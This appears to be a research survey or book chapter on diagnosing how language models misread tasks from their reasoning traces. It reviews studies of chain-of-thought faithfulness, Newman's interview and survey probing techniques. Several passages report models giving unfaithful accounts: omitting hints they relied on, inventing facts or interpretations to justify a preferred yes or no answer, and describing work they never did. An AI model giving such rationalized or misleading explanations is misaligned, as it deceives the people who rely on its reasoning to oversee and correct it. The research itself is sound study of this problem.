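Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every unmentioned hint as evidence of unfaithfulness. A rationale compresses a computation spread across a large network into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out, but what it includes may still be accurate. They reason that if a model omits a hint only because it can't include everything, it should sometimes mention the hint when it answers the same question repeatedly.

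To test this, they generated 128 responses to each question and kept those that gave the hinted answer. If *n* responses remain and *c* of them mention the hint, their measure is

faithful@*k* = the average over questions of 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* responses drawn at random all leave out the hint, so faithful@*k* is the chance that at least one mentions it. If 5 of 20 responses mention the hint, the chance is 25% with one draw and 72% with four.

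Zaman and Srivastava first tested three small models with hints in the form of a professor's suggestion, an answer hidden in metadata, or black squares marking an option. With the professor's suggestion, Google's gemma-3-4b-it reached almost 0.9 with 16 draws, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. With metadata or black squares, extra draws made little difference. Qwen-3-32B, a larger model that writes long traces, improved with extra draws for all three hints, most with the professor's suggestion.

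They recognized that faithful@*k* might only pick out the few occasions when a model happens to be faithful. They replied that chance would not produce a steady rise, or such different curves for different hints. But the measure can't fall as *k* grows, and it rises whenever some responses mention the hint and others don't. If each response had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, faithful@16 would be about 0.89; with a 0.2% chance, it would be about 0.03. Different rates of mention could therefore produce both the steep and the flat curves, whatever was happening in the responses that left the hint out.

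The judge in these experiments was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it detected were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on a stricter set of responses and reached the same conclusions. But false detections particularly affect faithful@*k*, because one false detection among the *k* responses is enough to count as a success. The results still suggest that a single rationale is a poor guide to what a model might mention if asked again.

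Their mediation analysis gives better evidence that a trace can affect the answer even when it omits the hint. They first added the hint to the question but kept the trace the model had written without it. The resulting change in the probability of the hinted answer is the hint's direct effect. Then they removed the hint from the question and substituted the trace the model had written after seeing it. Any change in that probability must come through the trace, so it is the hint's indirect effect. When the hint was the professor's suggestion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, although none of the traces mentioned the hint.

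An argument for fish can make a model more likely to answer "fish" even after the hint is removed. The argument then helps cause the answer, though it may still misstate why the model began to favor fish. The same could be true of a misreading. If a hint leads a model to write down an odd interpretation of a word, and that interpretation leads to the wrong answer, clearer wording might prevent the error even though the trace omits the hint.

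### Hints that need written work

Anthropic noted that its questions may have been too easy to require a reasoning trace. METR tested this by making the hints harder. It used math problems with whole-number answers, which are hard to guess, and kept only those that a model had failed in all 10 attempts. If the model solved a problem after receiving a hint, it had almost certainly used the hint.

The 131 hints ranged from small puzzles to plain statements of the answer. One puzzle is an email exchange about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta, leaving 8 inches. According to the emails, the answer to the mathematics problem is the original length plus 4, or 15. METR estimated the probability that a model would solve each hint without writing any reasoning. It called a hint trivial if this probability was at least 99%, and said the hint required a trace if the probability was at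 most 1%. The three hints that METR copied from Anthropic's earlier work were trivial for every model it tested.

METR then scored the traces in two ways. Under the strict definition, a trace had to acknowledge the hint, and models often failed to do so even when the hint was complex. Under the relaxed definition, a trace only had to show every major step in working out the hint. In METR's made-up example, the hint is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This trace passes only the relaxed test because it shows the calculation but gives a false source for it. Among 21,272 runs with hints that required a trace, METR found three that plausibly failed the relaxed test, and it suspected that even these might be labeling errors.

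METR also had OpenAI's o3 model read the problems and traces, without the hints, and classify each answer as coming from a hint or from real work on the problem. It correctly identified 99.3% of the answers that used a hint, including about 99% of those that used trivial hints, and correctly classified 96.2% of the others. However, METR had to write an unnatural prompt to make models use the hints reliably, and that prompt may also have made them more likely to mention the hints. o3's task was also easier than diagnosing a misunderstanding, because it had to choose between only two explanations, both given in advance.

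Many misreadings are more like METR's trivial hints than its puzzles. A model can count an absence as zero without writing anything, so METR's results give no reason to expect the rationale to mention it. But the reading may still affect the written calculation. If the model needs to work out the average on the page, it will write something like "225 divided by 4", and the 4 shows that the divisor includes the absence, even if the model never mentions absences. The investigator needs other lists to tell whether the model is counting absences as zero or always dividing by four.

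### An interpretation that served as an excuse

The hardest case for this kind of diagnosis comes from an experiment without hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions comparing two things, then reversed the order. If the answer to "Is X longer than Y?" is yes, the answer to "Is Y longer than X?" must be no. They collected 10 responses to each question in 4,834 such pairs.

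A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to all questions of the same type had to lean toward yes or no by at least 5 points. And this lean had to favor the wrong answer on the question the model got wrong more often. The conditions are meant to separate a systematic preference from ordinary mistakes.

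One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. It answered no in 198 of 200 responses. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it should have answered yes by the same reasoning, but it answered no in 126 of 200 responses. In the example Arcuschin and colleagues show, it argued that the two places were on different continents, so neither was south of the other in any meaningful sense.

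The model had no difficulty comparing these places by hemisphere when doing so led to "no". But someone who saw only the second response might conclude that the model interprets "south of" as applying only to places near each other, and that the question should say "at a lower latitude than". This diagnosis is tempting because the interpretation is specific, fits the answer, and is one a person might hold.

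The answers to the two questions do not rule out the false diagnosis, because "no" would be correct both times if "south of" applied only to nearby places. The table compares this reading with the ordinary one and with a simple preference for answering "no". The last question in the table comes from an earlier version of the dataset.

| Question | "South of" compares latitudes | "South of" applies only to nearby places | Model favors no |
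|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Ajay River south of the Salar de Arizaro? | No | No | No |
| Is the Salar de Arizaro south of the Ajay River? | Yes | No | No |
| Is Flagler Estates, Florida, south of Palatka, Florida? | Yes | Yes | No |

Reversing the question exposes the first rationale as an excuse, because the second rationale compares latitudes across continents without restricting "south of" to nearby places. An investigator who collected only the answers would see "no" twice, as the stated interpretation predicts, and might accept that diagnosis. They would also need to ask about nearby places, where the stated interpretation and a preference for "no" predict different answers. The 74 responses to the second question that were not "no" also count against a stable interpretation, since a model that consistently restricted "south of" to nearby places should have answered "no" almost every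 time.

Some of these answers may not be excuses. The prompt told the model that the question had a clear yes-or-no answer, so the model may have expressed a real objection to the question as a no. When Arcuschin and colleagues allowed models to answer "N/A", the rate of unfaithful pairs fell from 2.17% to 1.03% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It barely fell for GPT-4o-mini, from 13.49% to 12.81%, and rose slightly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The forced choice may therefore account for many of Gemini's cases, but it can't explain all the unfaithful pairs. It also doesn't explain why a model would object to one question in a pair and not the other.

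Ambiguous questions can produce the same pattern. Earlier versions of the study reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%. After the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions, the rates ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it wrote a short trace before answering, to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining data is still ambiguous, which could matter for the models with the lowest rates. An investigator who sees a model change its interpretation should therefore check whether both interpretations are reasonable before concluding that the model is rationalizing its answer.

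Models also invented facts to support an answer. When asked whether *The Great Hunt* was longer than *House of Leaves*, Gemini 1.5 Pro usually gave *The Great Hunt* more than 800 pages. When asked whether *House of Leaves* was longer, it usually gave *The Great Hunt* about 600. It kept *House of Leaves* at about 700, so the numbers supported a yes to both questions. The model interpreted "longer" the same way both times, so rewording the question would be pointless.

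Among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, only the facts changed in a median of 52% of those pairs, and the argument changed, sometimes along with the facts, in a median of 45%. Only some of the argument changes involve the meaning of the question. In one argument change, Gemini 1.5 Pro claimed that US zip codes increase from west to east, then claimed the opposite when the question was reversed. Invented interpretations are a fraction of an already small share of all pairs. But an investigator usually starts from a wrong answer, and each unfaithful pair contains a question that the model often gets wrong, so invented interpretations should be more common among the cases investigators examine than among responses in general.

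Arcuschin and colleagues have not established that models settle on a preferred answer before constructing an argument for it. Reversing a question might instead change which facts a model recalls, and those facts might then determine the answer. But different recall can't explain a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, in which the argument changed and the facts did not. The researchers could also partly predict how strongly Llama 3.3 70B favored yes or no on a type of question from its internal activity before it began reasoning. Their best predictor accounted for about two-thirds of the variation, although they selected it from many layers and positions in the prompt.

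### Right answers with invalid traces

A trace can also contain a misreading that doesn't affect the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* tested this with synthetic grade-school problems. A typical problem is to find how many organs a salt marsh has, given the number of manatees in each marsh and enough information to work out the number of organs in each manatee. Because a program generated the problems, another program could check whether each step in a trace used the right quantities.

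The researchers trained small models, about the size of GPT-2, on valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations. On new problems with 15 operations, only 0.5% of correct answers had invalid traces. This rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% (750 of 2,376) at 23, the hardest level. Just over half of these 750 traces were well formed and had no arithmetic errors. They failed only when the program compared them with the problem, nearly always because a step used the wrong quantity.

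A model that uses the wrong quantity can still get the right answer if the two quantities have the same value. In one example, a salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands, so confusing the two makes no difference. Such coincidences are probably more common in these problems than in ordinary arithmetic, because they use only the numbers 0 to 22. They can also happen in the grading example, where a list without absences gives the right average under either reading. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that a misreading in the trace is harmless, since the next problem may give the two quantities different values.

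A trace can also suggest a misreading when the model has answered the right question. In every training problem, the question asked for the last quantity in a chain of calculations. The researchers then took new problems and changed only which quantity the question asked for. When asked how many salivary glands a manatee has, the model tended to go on to calculate the number of organs in the whole marsh. In problems with many irrelevant sentences, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Because these answers were correct, a habit from training explains the extra steps better than a misreading does.

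The researchers trained models on traces that belonged to unrelated problems. On problems of familiar lengths, these models answered 82% correctly, though their traces described quantities from other problems. Models trained to give only the answer got 88% right, so the irrelevant traces evidently didn't help. The researchers warn against extrapolating from such small models to the most capable ones, and they didn't measure whether the traces were faithful. They conclude that using a model's traces to infer how it reasons requires tests that change the problem.

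Larger models can also describe work they haven't shown. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a competition problem about when the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has solutions in positive integers. The model found that one set of values for *n* = 2 failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every *n* of 2 or more, and gave the correct answer, *n* = 1. In a separate conversation, the same model judged that step invalid.

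### Which errors mislead a diagnosis most

Invented interpretations are the greatest threat to a diagnosis because they look like the evidence the investigator hoped to find. They name a particular reading and explain the error, and may even predict the next answer, as in the case of the river and the salt flat. By contrast, an investigator can check whether the steps of a trace support its answer, and can often make up for an omission by collecting more rationales or reading the working.

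A repair based on an invented interpretation will probably fail. If the investigator replaces "south of" with "at a lower latitude than", the model can no longer give the same justification. But if it tends to answer "no" regardless of the wording, it may give another argument or misstate a fact. Continued errors after the rewrite would be reason to doubt the diagnosis.

A rationale that omits an interpretation is only weak evidence that the model isn't using it, unless models usually state that interpretation. Suppose an investigator thinks there is an even chance that a model is counting absences as zero, and that this reading appears in a proportion *m* of the model's rationales if the model is using it and in none otherwise. If a rationale doesn't mention the reading, the probability that the model is using it falls from 50% to (1 − *m*)/(2 − *m*). That is 43% if *m* is 25%, the rate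 at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints, and 9% if *m* is 90%. An investigator can't assume the higher rate for readings of a task, because a model can apply many of them without writing anything down.

More rationales would help if each had an independent chance of mentioning the reading. With *m* at 25%, four rationales that all omitted it would lower the probability to 24%. But a model may omit the same thing every time, as the small models almost always did with metadata and black squares. An investigator should therefore treat an unmentioned reading as possible until the model's answers to other inputs rule it out.

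## Choosing which reasoning to collect and how to ask for it

An investigator studying how a model interpreted a task may have four kinds of text to work with: the raw reasoning trace, a provider's summary of it, a post-hoc explanation, and a restatement of the task that the model writes when asked separately. Some leading developers no longer give outsiders the raw trace, so investigators often depend on text they have to request. The wording of the request matters because a question about a misreading can suggest that misreading to the model.

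### From computation to explanation

Li and colleagues sort evidence about a model's reasoning into four access tiers, by how close it is to the model's computation. Tier I is the computation itself, which researchers study by measuring or altering activity inside the network. Tier II is the raw trace, Tier III is a processed version such as a provider's summary, and Tier IV is the explanation a user sees in an interface or report. Each step from Tier I to Tier IV can lose information or add distortions.

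Suppose the model that averaged the student's grades wrote in its raw trace, "Absence excluded, so no credit, put 0. Or leave it out? Four entries, divide by 4." A summary might read, "The model added the scores and divided by the number of entries," which keeps the calculation but omits that the model considered the right reading. A summarizer could also write, following the prompt's wording, that the model "excluded the absence", crediting it with an interpretation it didn't act on. The explanation shown to the user might be that 56.25 is the average across all four tests, which sounds like a deliberate choice. Li and colleagues suggest that such explanations may favor clarity, compliance with policy or persuasion over an accurate account of the reasoning. But their experiments covered only Tiers I and II, so they don't show how often summaries and explanations distort a trace.

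A separately requested restatement doesn't belong to any tier, because it comes from a new computation in which the model rereads the prompt and describes it, with no answer to justify. Investigators can request one from any model, but the model may interpret an instruction differently when describing it than when carrying it out.

### What developers disclose

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation from late 2026, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. The newest Claude models return no reasoning text by default, but developers can request a summary written by a different model. OpenAI also withholds raw reasoning and provides summaries only on request. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* still listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet as returning its full reasoning. An outsider who repeated the planted-hint experiments on Anthropic's current models would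 be testing the summarizer as well as the model.

Some outside evaluators do get more access. Davies and Bearman (2026) reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to October 2026 in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They note that developers shared raw traces of internal models with METR for a pilot risk assessment, and that Google DeepMind says it may grant access where a specific safety question justifies it. Developers have reason to be cautious because competitors could train models on the traces, and because traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

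Raw traces are easier to get from other developers. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, and Mistral's Magistral as showing them to both developers and ordinary users. An investigator who runs a misread prompt through one of these models and reads its trace could find an interpretation that the wording allows, but would not learn whether the original model used it.

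Even a raw trace may contain less reasoning than it used to. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can do a "greatly expanded" range of tasks without writing any reasoning.

When working as agents, some Claude models write short progress updates between steps for the person watching. If a developer has requested summaries of the model's reasoning, these updates arrive in the same form as the summaries, and the developer can't tell them apart. An investigator could therefore mistake a note written for the user for a record of how the model reached its decision.

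Developers' settings also affect what a model can see when an investigator asks about an earlier answer. OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 don't receive their reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation by default, but GPT-5.6 and most current Claude models do. If a teacher asks one of these newer models how it treated the absence, it can consult its earlier reasoning, which the teacher can't see. An older model has only the prompt and its own reply, so it has to infer how it interpreted the task, much as another reader would.

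Access to the trace makes an accurate explanation possible but doesn't guarantee one. OpenAI lets developers choose whether GPT-5.6 receives its earlier reasoning, so an investigator could ask the same follow-up question several times with the trace and several times without it. If the model mentioned the zero reading only when it had the trace, the trace probably contained that reading.

### Newman's interview

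In the 1970s the Australian educator M. Anne Newman developed an interview to help teachers work out whether a pupil had misunderstood a problem or had understood it but failed to solve it. *Implications of Newman Research* (Ellerton and Clements, 1992) describes how the interviewer returns to a problem that the pupil got wrong and makes five requests in a fixed order. The table pairs each request with an error that a model could make in the grading task.

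| Stage | Newman's request | Possible error in the grading task |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | "Please read the question to me." | The model misses the word "excluded". |
| Comprehension | "Tell me what the question is asking you to do." | It takes "excluded" to mean "given no credit". |
| Transformation | "Tell me a method you can use" | It knows that the absence shouldn't count but plans to divide by four. |
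| Process skills | "Show me how you worked out the answer" | It adds 80, 70 and 75 and gets 215. |
| Encoding | "Now write down your answer" | It works out 75 but reports 225. |

In most of the studies that Ellerton and Clements review, researchers classified an error by the first stage at which the pupil went wrong. One 11-year-old Malaysian girl answered "All" to a problem in which one child eats a quarter of a pizza and the other eats two-thirds. The right answer is eleven-twelfths. When interviewed, she read the question correctly, restated it as how much of the pizza they ate in total, and said she should add. Then she drew a quarter of a pizza and marked off two more parts, each labeled a third, which apparently filled the whole pizza. Ellerton and Clements classify this as a transformation error because she understood the question but didn't find a workable way to answer it.

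A restatement alone would have shown only that she understood the question, so an investigator who asks a model to restate a task should also ask for a method.

Ellerton and Clements combined five studies from Papua New Guinea, India, Malaysia and Thailand, covering more than 3,200 errors. Comprehension accounted for 28%, transformation for 26%, process skills for 22% and carelessness for 15%. But in an Australian study of older pupils, only about 15% of errors first arose at the reading, comprehension or transformation stages. Ellerton and Clements (1996) later found "strikingly different error patterns" for different questions. There is no reason to expect any of these proportions to hold for language models.

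Newman's interview examines a new attempt at the problem, which the pupil may get right. When that happened, the interviewers still made all five requests to find out whether carelessness or lack of motivation had caused the original error. A model may also get the problem right on a new attempt, so an investigator can first collect several new answers to the unchanged prompt to see whether the error recurs.

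Using Newman's sequence in a single conversation creates another problem, because each reply becomes part of the input for the next. A model that has just restated the task correctly may then solve it without repeating the original error. Separate conversations avoid this, but the investigator then can't be sure that the restatement and the calculation reflect the same reading of the task.

### Probes from survey research

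Survey designers, by contrast, usually blame a misunderstanding on the question and rewrite it, as the author of a misread prompt might. In the 1980s, survey researchers and psychologists developed cognitive interviewing, which tests draft questions on a few volunteers. *Cognitive Interviewing* (Willis, 1999) explains the two main techniques. Volunteers either think aloud while they answer, as in Ericsson and Simon's research, or answer first and then respond to follow-up questions called probes.

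| Willis's probe | What it helps to separate | Version for the grading task |
|---|---|---|
| "What does the term 'outpatient' mean to you?" | A misread word from a misread question | What does "excluded" mean in this instruction? |
| "Can you repeat the question I just asked in your own words?" | The intended question from the one understood | Restate this instruction in your own words. |
| "How sure are you that your health insurance covers drug and alcohol treatment?" | A firm answer from a guess | How sure are you about what to do with absences? |
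| "How did you arrive at that answer?" | Different routes to the same answer | How did you arrive at 56.25? |

One draft question asked how long someone had used a cane, wheelchair or walker. Some volunteers counted the years since first use, and others counted only the years of use. For someone who had used a device for two five-year periods since 1960, the answer was about 30 years under the first reading and 10 under the second. Both readings were reasonable, so the interviewers asked the survey's sponsor which one it wanted. The revised question asked how long ago the person first used the device. Continuous users would have given the same answer under either reading, so interviewing only them might have missed the problem.

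Open-ended probes can also reveal readings the investigator hadn't considered. In a book also called *Cognitive Interviewing*, Willis recalls telling young children that a poodle had nine puppies and a collie had five, then asking how many more puppies the poodle had. Several said "none" or "zero", so he asked, "How did you get that?" "None" would be correct if the question meant how many puppies the poodle had besides the nine. Asking "Did you subtract five from nine?" would have been less likely to reveal this reading.

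Willis warns against questions that suggest a single possibility, such as "Did you think the question was asking just about physicians?" It is better to add "or about any type of health professional". Similarly, the teacher shouldn't ask "Did you count the absence as zero?", because the model can simply agree. A more neutral question is whether the model left the absence out, counted it as zero or did something else. But even this list may include a reading the model hadn't considered, so the open question should come first.

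A neutral question can still lead people to invent an answer if it assumes that they have one. Willis tested the question "What is the primary reason you have not tested your home for radon?" Many people had never thought much about it, but instead of saying so, they tried to think of more defensible reasons. Willis and the sponsor decided to delete the question. Asking a model why it chose one reading of a task carries the same risk.

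### Three requests to a model

The request should be about the task rather than the model's internal reasoning, partly because several recent Claude models may refuse to reproduce that reasoning in a reply. Anthropic tells developers to read the separate summaries of the reasoning instead.

"Restate what is asked" is the least suggestive request because it doesn't mention absences or imply that anything is wrong. In a new conversation, the model also has no earlier answer to make the restatement fit. But the model can simply repeat the ambiguous wording, and the teacher learns nothing new from "Find the average, excluding absences." Asking for the restatement as a formula or a step-by-step procedure forces the model to specify the divisor, but it may also make the model settle a point it would otherwise have passed over.

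Asking the model to "list what you assumed" is better for finding information missing from a prompt. If the teacher never mentioned absences, the model may reply that it assumed they count as zero, and the teacher will know what to add. But the request implies that the model made assumptions, so it may supply some even if it made none, as Willis's volunteers supplied reasons for not testing for radon. A long list may show what a careful reader could question rather than what affected the answer.

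Asking the model to "give an input on which two readings would differ" produces an example that the investigator can check. A useful reply would be the scores 90 and 60 with one absence, which average 75 if the absence is ignored and 50 if it counts as zero. The request assumes that a second reading exists, and a model may invent a far-fetched one. Even a good example shows only that the model can tell the readings apart. To find out which one it acts on, the investigator has to give it the same scores and absence in a new conversation and ask only for the average.

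### Ambiguity that models recognize only when asked

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models that can recognize an ambiguous question mention the ambiguity when they answer it. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because the answer differs for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. They gave 10 models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of questions that people have marked as ambiguous or not. One prompt asked for an answer. Another asked the model to judge whether the question was ambiguous, explain why and list any interpretations.

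When asked whether questions were ambiguous, GPT-4.1 labeled 75.5% of the ambiguous ones correctly. When asked to answer them, it requested clarification only 0.3% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest rate of any model, 4.9%, but it requested clarification slightly more often on unambiguous questions. The model that classified these responses was somewhat inconsistent. It labeled only 91.7% of GPT-4.1's responses as plain answers, though its other labels imply more than 99%. Even if all the rest were requests for clarification, GPT-4.1's rate would be only 8.3%. The models are old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may behave differently.

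When asked about ambiguity, GPT-4.1 called about 52% of the unambiguous questions ambiguous. A "yes" therefore raised the probability that a question was ambiguous only from 57.5%, the share of ambiguous questions in the sample, to about 66%. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real ambiguities that the labelers missed. But GPT-4.1 also called 52% of the questions ambiguous after people had rewritten them to remove the ambiguity. An investigator who repairs a prompt and asks whether it is still ambiguous may therefore get a "yes" about half the time.

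The prompt for this judgment was balanced in Willis's sense, since it described both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. Balanced wording evidently doesn't prevent false alarms. The threshold for calling a question ambiguous also varied greatly between models given the same prompt. GPT-4 correctly labeled only 15% of the ambiguous questions but about 94% of the unambiguous ones.

Su and Cardie attribute the gap between judging and answering to models failing to show what they know, perhaps because training rewards direct answers. Alternatively, asking about ambiguity may itself make the model look for other readings. A model asked who played Annie might think of one film and answer, then consider the others only when asked whether the question is ambiguous. Under either explanation, a confident answer doesn't show that the model saw only one reading, and a list of readings written on request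 doesn't show that the model considered them when it answered.

When the models correctly called a question ambiguous, they cited people or things with the same name more often than human annotators did, and uncertainty about scope, such as which part of a larger whole the question covers, less often. Whether an average covers every scheduled test or only those the student took is a question of scope, so a model's list of possible readings may omit the one that matters to the teacher.

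### Sessions, samples and wording

To find out how a model reads the wording of a task, investigators should start a new conversation, where the model has no earlier answer to justify. They should include the original instructions and documents, since these can change how the model judges the question. When Su and Cardie supplied relevant Wikipedia passages, GPT-4o recognized 62.4% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 80.3% without them.

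Investigators should ask about a particular answer in the original conversation, where the model may still have its reasoning trace. They should leave the earlier messages unchanged, because editing them can make the request fail on the newest Claude models, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models lose any reasoning that came after the edit. They should also ask soon. Willis, like Ericsson and Simon, prefers to question people before they forget what they were thinking. A model doesn't forget in the same way, but every intervening exchange gives it more material for constructing a reason.

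The investigator shouldn't reveal that the answer was wrong. "How did you arrive at 56.25?" lets the model describe a correct or incorrect interpretation, whereas "What did you misunderstand?" prompts it to report a misunderstanding. Open questions should come before questions that list possible readings, and a question that names a single suspected reading should have its own conversation. The investigator can also ask the same questions about a clearer prompt, such as "Find the average of the tests the student sat." If the model reports the same doubt about absences there, the doubt probably comes from the investigator's questions rather than the original prompt's wording.

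One reply to any of these requests isn't enough. Developers can't change the settings that control randomness in the output of Anthropic's newest models, so the same prompt can produce different restatements. If a reading appears in a fifth of restatements and the samples are independent, ten samples will miss it about 11% of the time, and twenty about 1%. The investigator should record how often each reading appears rather than pick the most revealing reply. If six of ten restatements exclude the absence and four count it as zero, the instruction probably needs clearer wording, whichever reading produced the original answer.

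## Checking whether asking for reasons changes the behavior

Suppose the teacher's model normally returns just a number, and it returns 56.25 for the student with one absence. To find out why, the teacher adds "explain your reasoning first" to the prompt. The model now writes that it should leave the absence out, divides 225 by 3 and answers 75. This explanation may accurately describe how the model got 75, but the teacher still doesn't know how the model interpreted the task when it answered 56.25.

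In this case the new answer reveals the problem. But an investigator who only ran the prompt with the request would conclude that the model treats absences correctly, even if it counts them as zero when nobody asks for reasons. The request may also cause a misreading, and the investigator may then rewrite an instruction that the model normally follows correctly. An investigator therefore needs to know how much the request changes the model's behavior before interpreting the reasons it gives.

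### Silent controls in psychology

Psychologists measure reactivity by comparing people who talk while they work with people who do the same task in silence. The meta-analysis mentioned earlier (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) covered 94 studies and nearly 3,500 participants. It found a correlation of −.03 between thinking aloud and performance, which is indistinguishable from zero, but people who had to describe or explain their thinking did better than people who worked in silence. Asking a model for its reasons is a request to explain, so the near-zero result for thinking aloud doesn't apply to it.

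Even thinking aloud can have large effects on some tasks. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) had 24 students unscramble anagrams, complete visual patterns known as Raven's matrices, add three three-digit numbers in their heads, and choose which of two gambles had the higher expected payoff. A typical pair of gambles was a 32% chance of $6.90, worth $2.21 on average, and a 54% chance of $4.30, worth $2.32. Each student did all four tasks, each under a different condition, so some worked on the gambles in silence while others thought aloud.

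| Task | Accuracy when thinking aloud | Average time in silence | Average time aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | 20 points higher | 33.8 s | 41.2 s |
| Mental addition | 14 points lower | 14.8 s | 15.9 s |
| Anagrams | No reliable change | 14.2 s | 20.4 s |
| Raven's matrices | No reliable change | 35.8 s | 38.4 s |

Across the four tasks combined, accuracy did not differ reliably between talking and silence. An average effect near zero, like the one Fox and colleagues found, can therefore include substantial effects in opposite directions.

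Ericsson and Simon's theory only partly predicted which tasks would change. Mental addition puts a heavy load on short-term memory, so the drop there was unsurprising. But the gambles changed too, when the theory implied they shouldn't. Raven's matrices seemed likely to change because people have to turn pictures into words, yet this was the only task with no reliable change in accuracy or time. Russo and colleagues suggested that students may have multiplied more carefully on the gambles because someone was listening, but they couldn't test this. Only six students did each task in silence and six others did it aloud, so differences between the students may also have contributed. Whatever the explanation, theory couldn't predict which tasks would be unaffected, so Russo and colleagues wanted researchers to include a silent control group each time and compare its accuracy and speed with those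 of the people who talked.

Asking afterward did not solve the problem. In other conditions, students solved each problem silently and then reported what they had been thinking. Their accuracy still tended to shift in the same direction as when they thought aloud, perhaps because they knew they would have to report. The reports were also poor. Students who could see only their own answer made 4.6 statements about each Raven's problem, compared with 17.7 from students thinking aloud, so they had apparently forgotten most of what they had considered (an error of omission). Students who could see the original addition problem made 13.3 statements, compared with 10.1 from students thinking aloud, probably because some had worked through the sum again and described that (an error of commission).

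The comparison is imperfect, because people thinking aloud may also leave things out. But Russo and colleagues considered fabrication more serious than omission, since a researcher will analyze an invented thought as if it had occurred. Like the students who could see the problem, a model explaining an earlier answer usually has access to the whole prompt and can easily work out a plausible solution.

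### When explaining makes performance worse

Putting something into words can also harm performance. In 1990 Schooler and Engstler-Schooler found that people who had described a face were worse at recognizing it afterward, an effect called verbal overshadowing. Recognition depends largely on how the features of a face are arranged, but people tend to describe the features one at a time. Ericsson (2002) attributed the effect to instructions to describe something, rather than to thinking aloud freely.

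Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used findings like this to predict where written reasoning would hurt language models' performance. They adapted six tasks that people do worse at when they think verbally, and tested the models of the time with and without an instruction to reason first. On three of the tasks, most models did worse when they reasoned. In the face task, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64% to 51%. In another, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden pattern and had to judge whether a new string followed it too. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% on this task, and guessing would give 50%.

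The last of the three tasks is the most useful for diagnosis. A model had to learn which of two categories each of ten vehicles belonged to, going through the list up to 15 times with feedback after every guess. One feature gave the right category for eight of the vehicles. Each vehicle also had a unique license plate, so a model could memorize the answers instead. GPT-4o got all ten right by the second or third pass when it answered directly. When it reasoned before each guess, it stayed at about eight even after 15 passes, apparently because it kept relying on the feature that worked for most of the vehicles.

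Someone who read those rationales might conclude that GPT-4o had taken the task to be finding a rule rather than labeling every vehicle correctly. That would be a reasonable diagnosis of what the model did when it reasoned, but not of what it did when it answered directly. With an explicit instruction to match license plates, the model did as well when it reasoned as when it answered directly. An investigator could therefore have believed the diagnosis was confirmed after fixing an error that the request for reasons had caused.

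On the other three tasks, reasoning had mixed effects or helped. For example, GPT-4o's accuracy at detecting logical inconsistencies rose from 53% to 94% on one set of statements. Liu and colleagues suggest that models can draw on formal logic from their training, while the people in the original experiment had no such expertise.

These models are now old, but the effect of reasoning still varies across newer models and tasks. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 with and without extended reasoning on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and Opus 4's by 2.5. Almost all of Opus 4's gain came from logic questions, and its accuracy on reading comprehension changed by only 0.2 points. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B did worse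 with reasoning on when it was given one worked example, while reasoning made little difference to Gemma4-31B.

Some of these changes may involve how a model interprets the question. According to *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense questions, extended reasoning helped models on questions about social intent, where they had to get past an overly literal first reading. On questions with tricks of semantic scope, it sometimes led them away from a correct first answer. In both cases, a rationale from the reasoning condition would mislead the teacher about the direct condition.

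Accuracy can also understate how much asking for reasons changes a model's answers. If the request corrects ten answers and spoils ten others, accuracy stays the same although twenty answers have changed. An investigator should therefore compare individual answers with and without the request.

### The same questions with and without reasons

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, a study of whether models can stand in for people in housing surveys. Each prompt described a person's political party and whether they rented or owned their home. The model then predicted how that person would respond to affordable housing an eighth of a mile away and two miles away. Three open models answered 90 matched sets of questions in three formats: a choice alone, a choice followed by a brief explanation, and a brief explanation followed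 by a choice. Each set had four main questions, giving 360 comparisons between the choice-only format and each of the other two.

| Model | Choice first: answers that differed from choice only | Explanation first: answers that differed from choice only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
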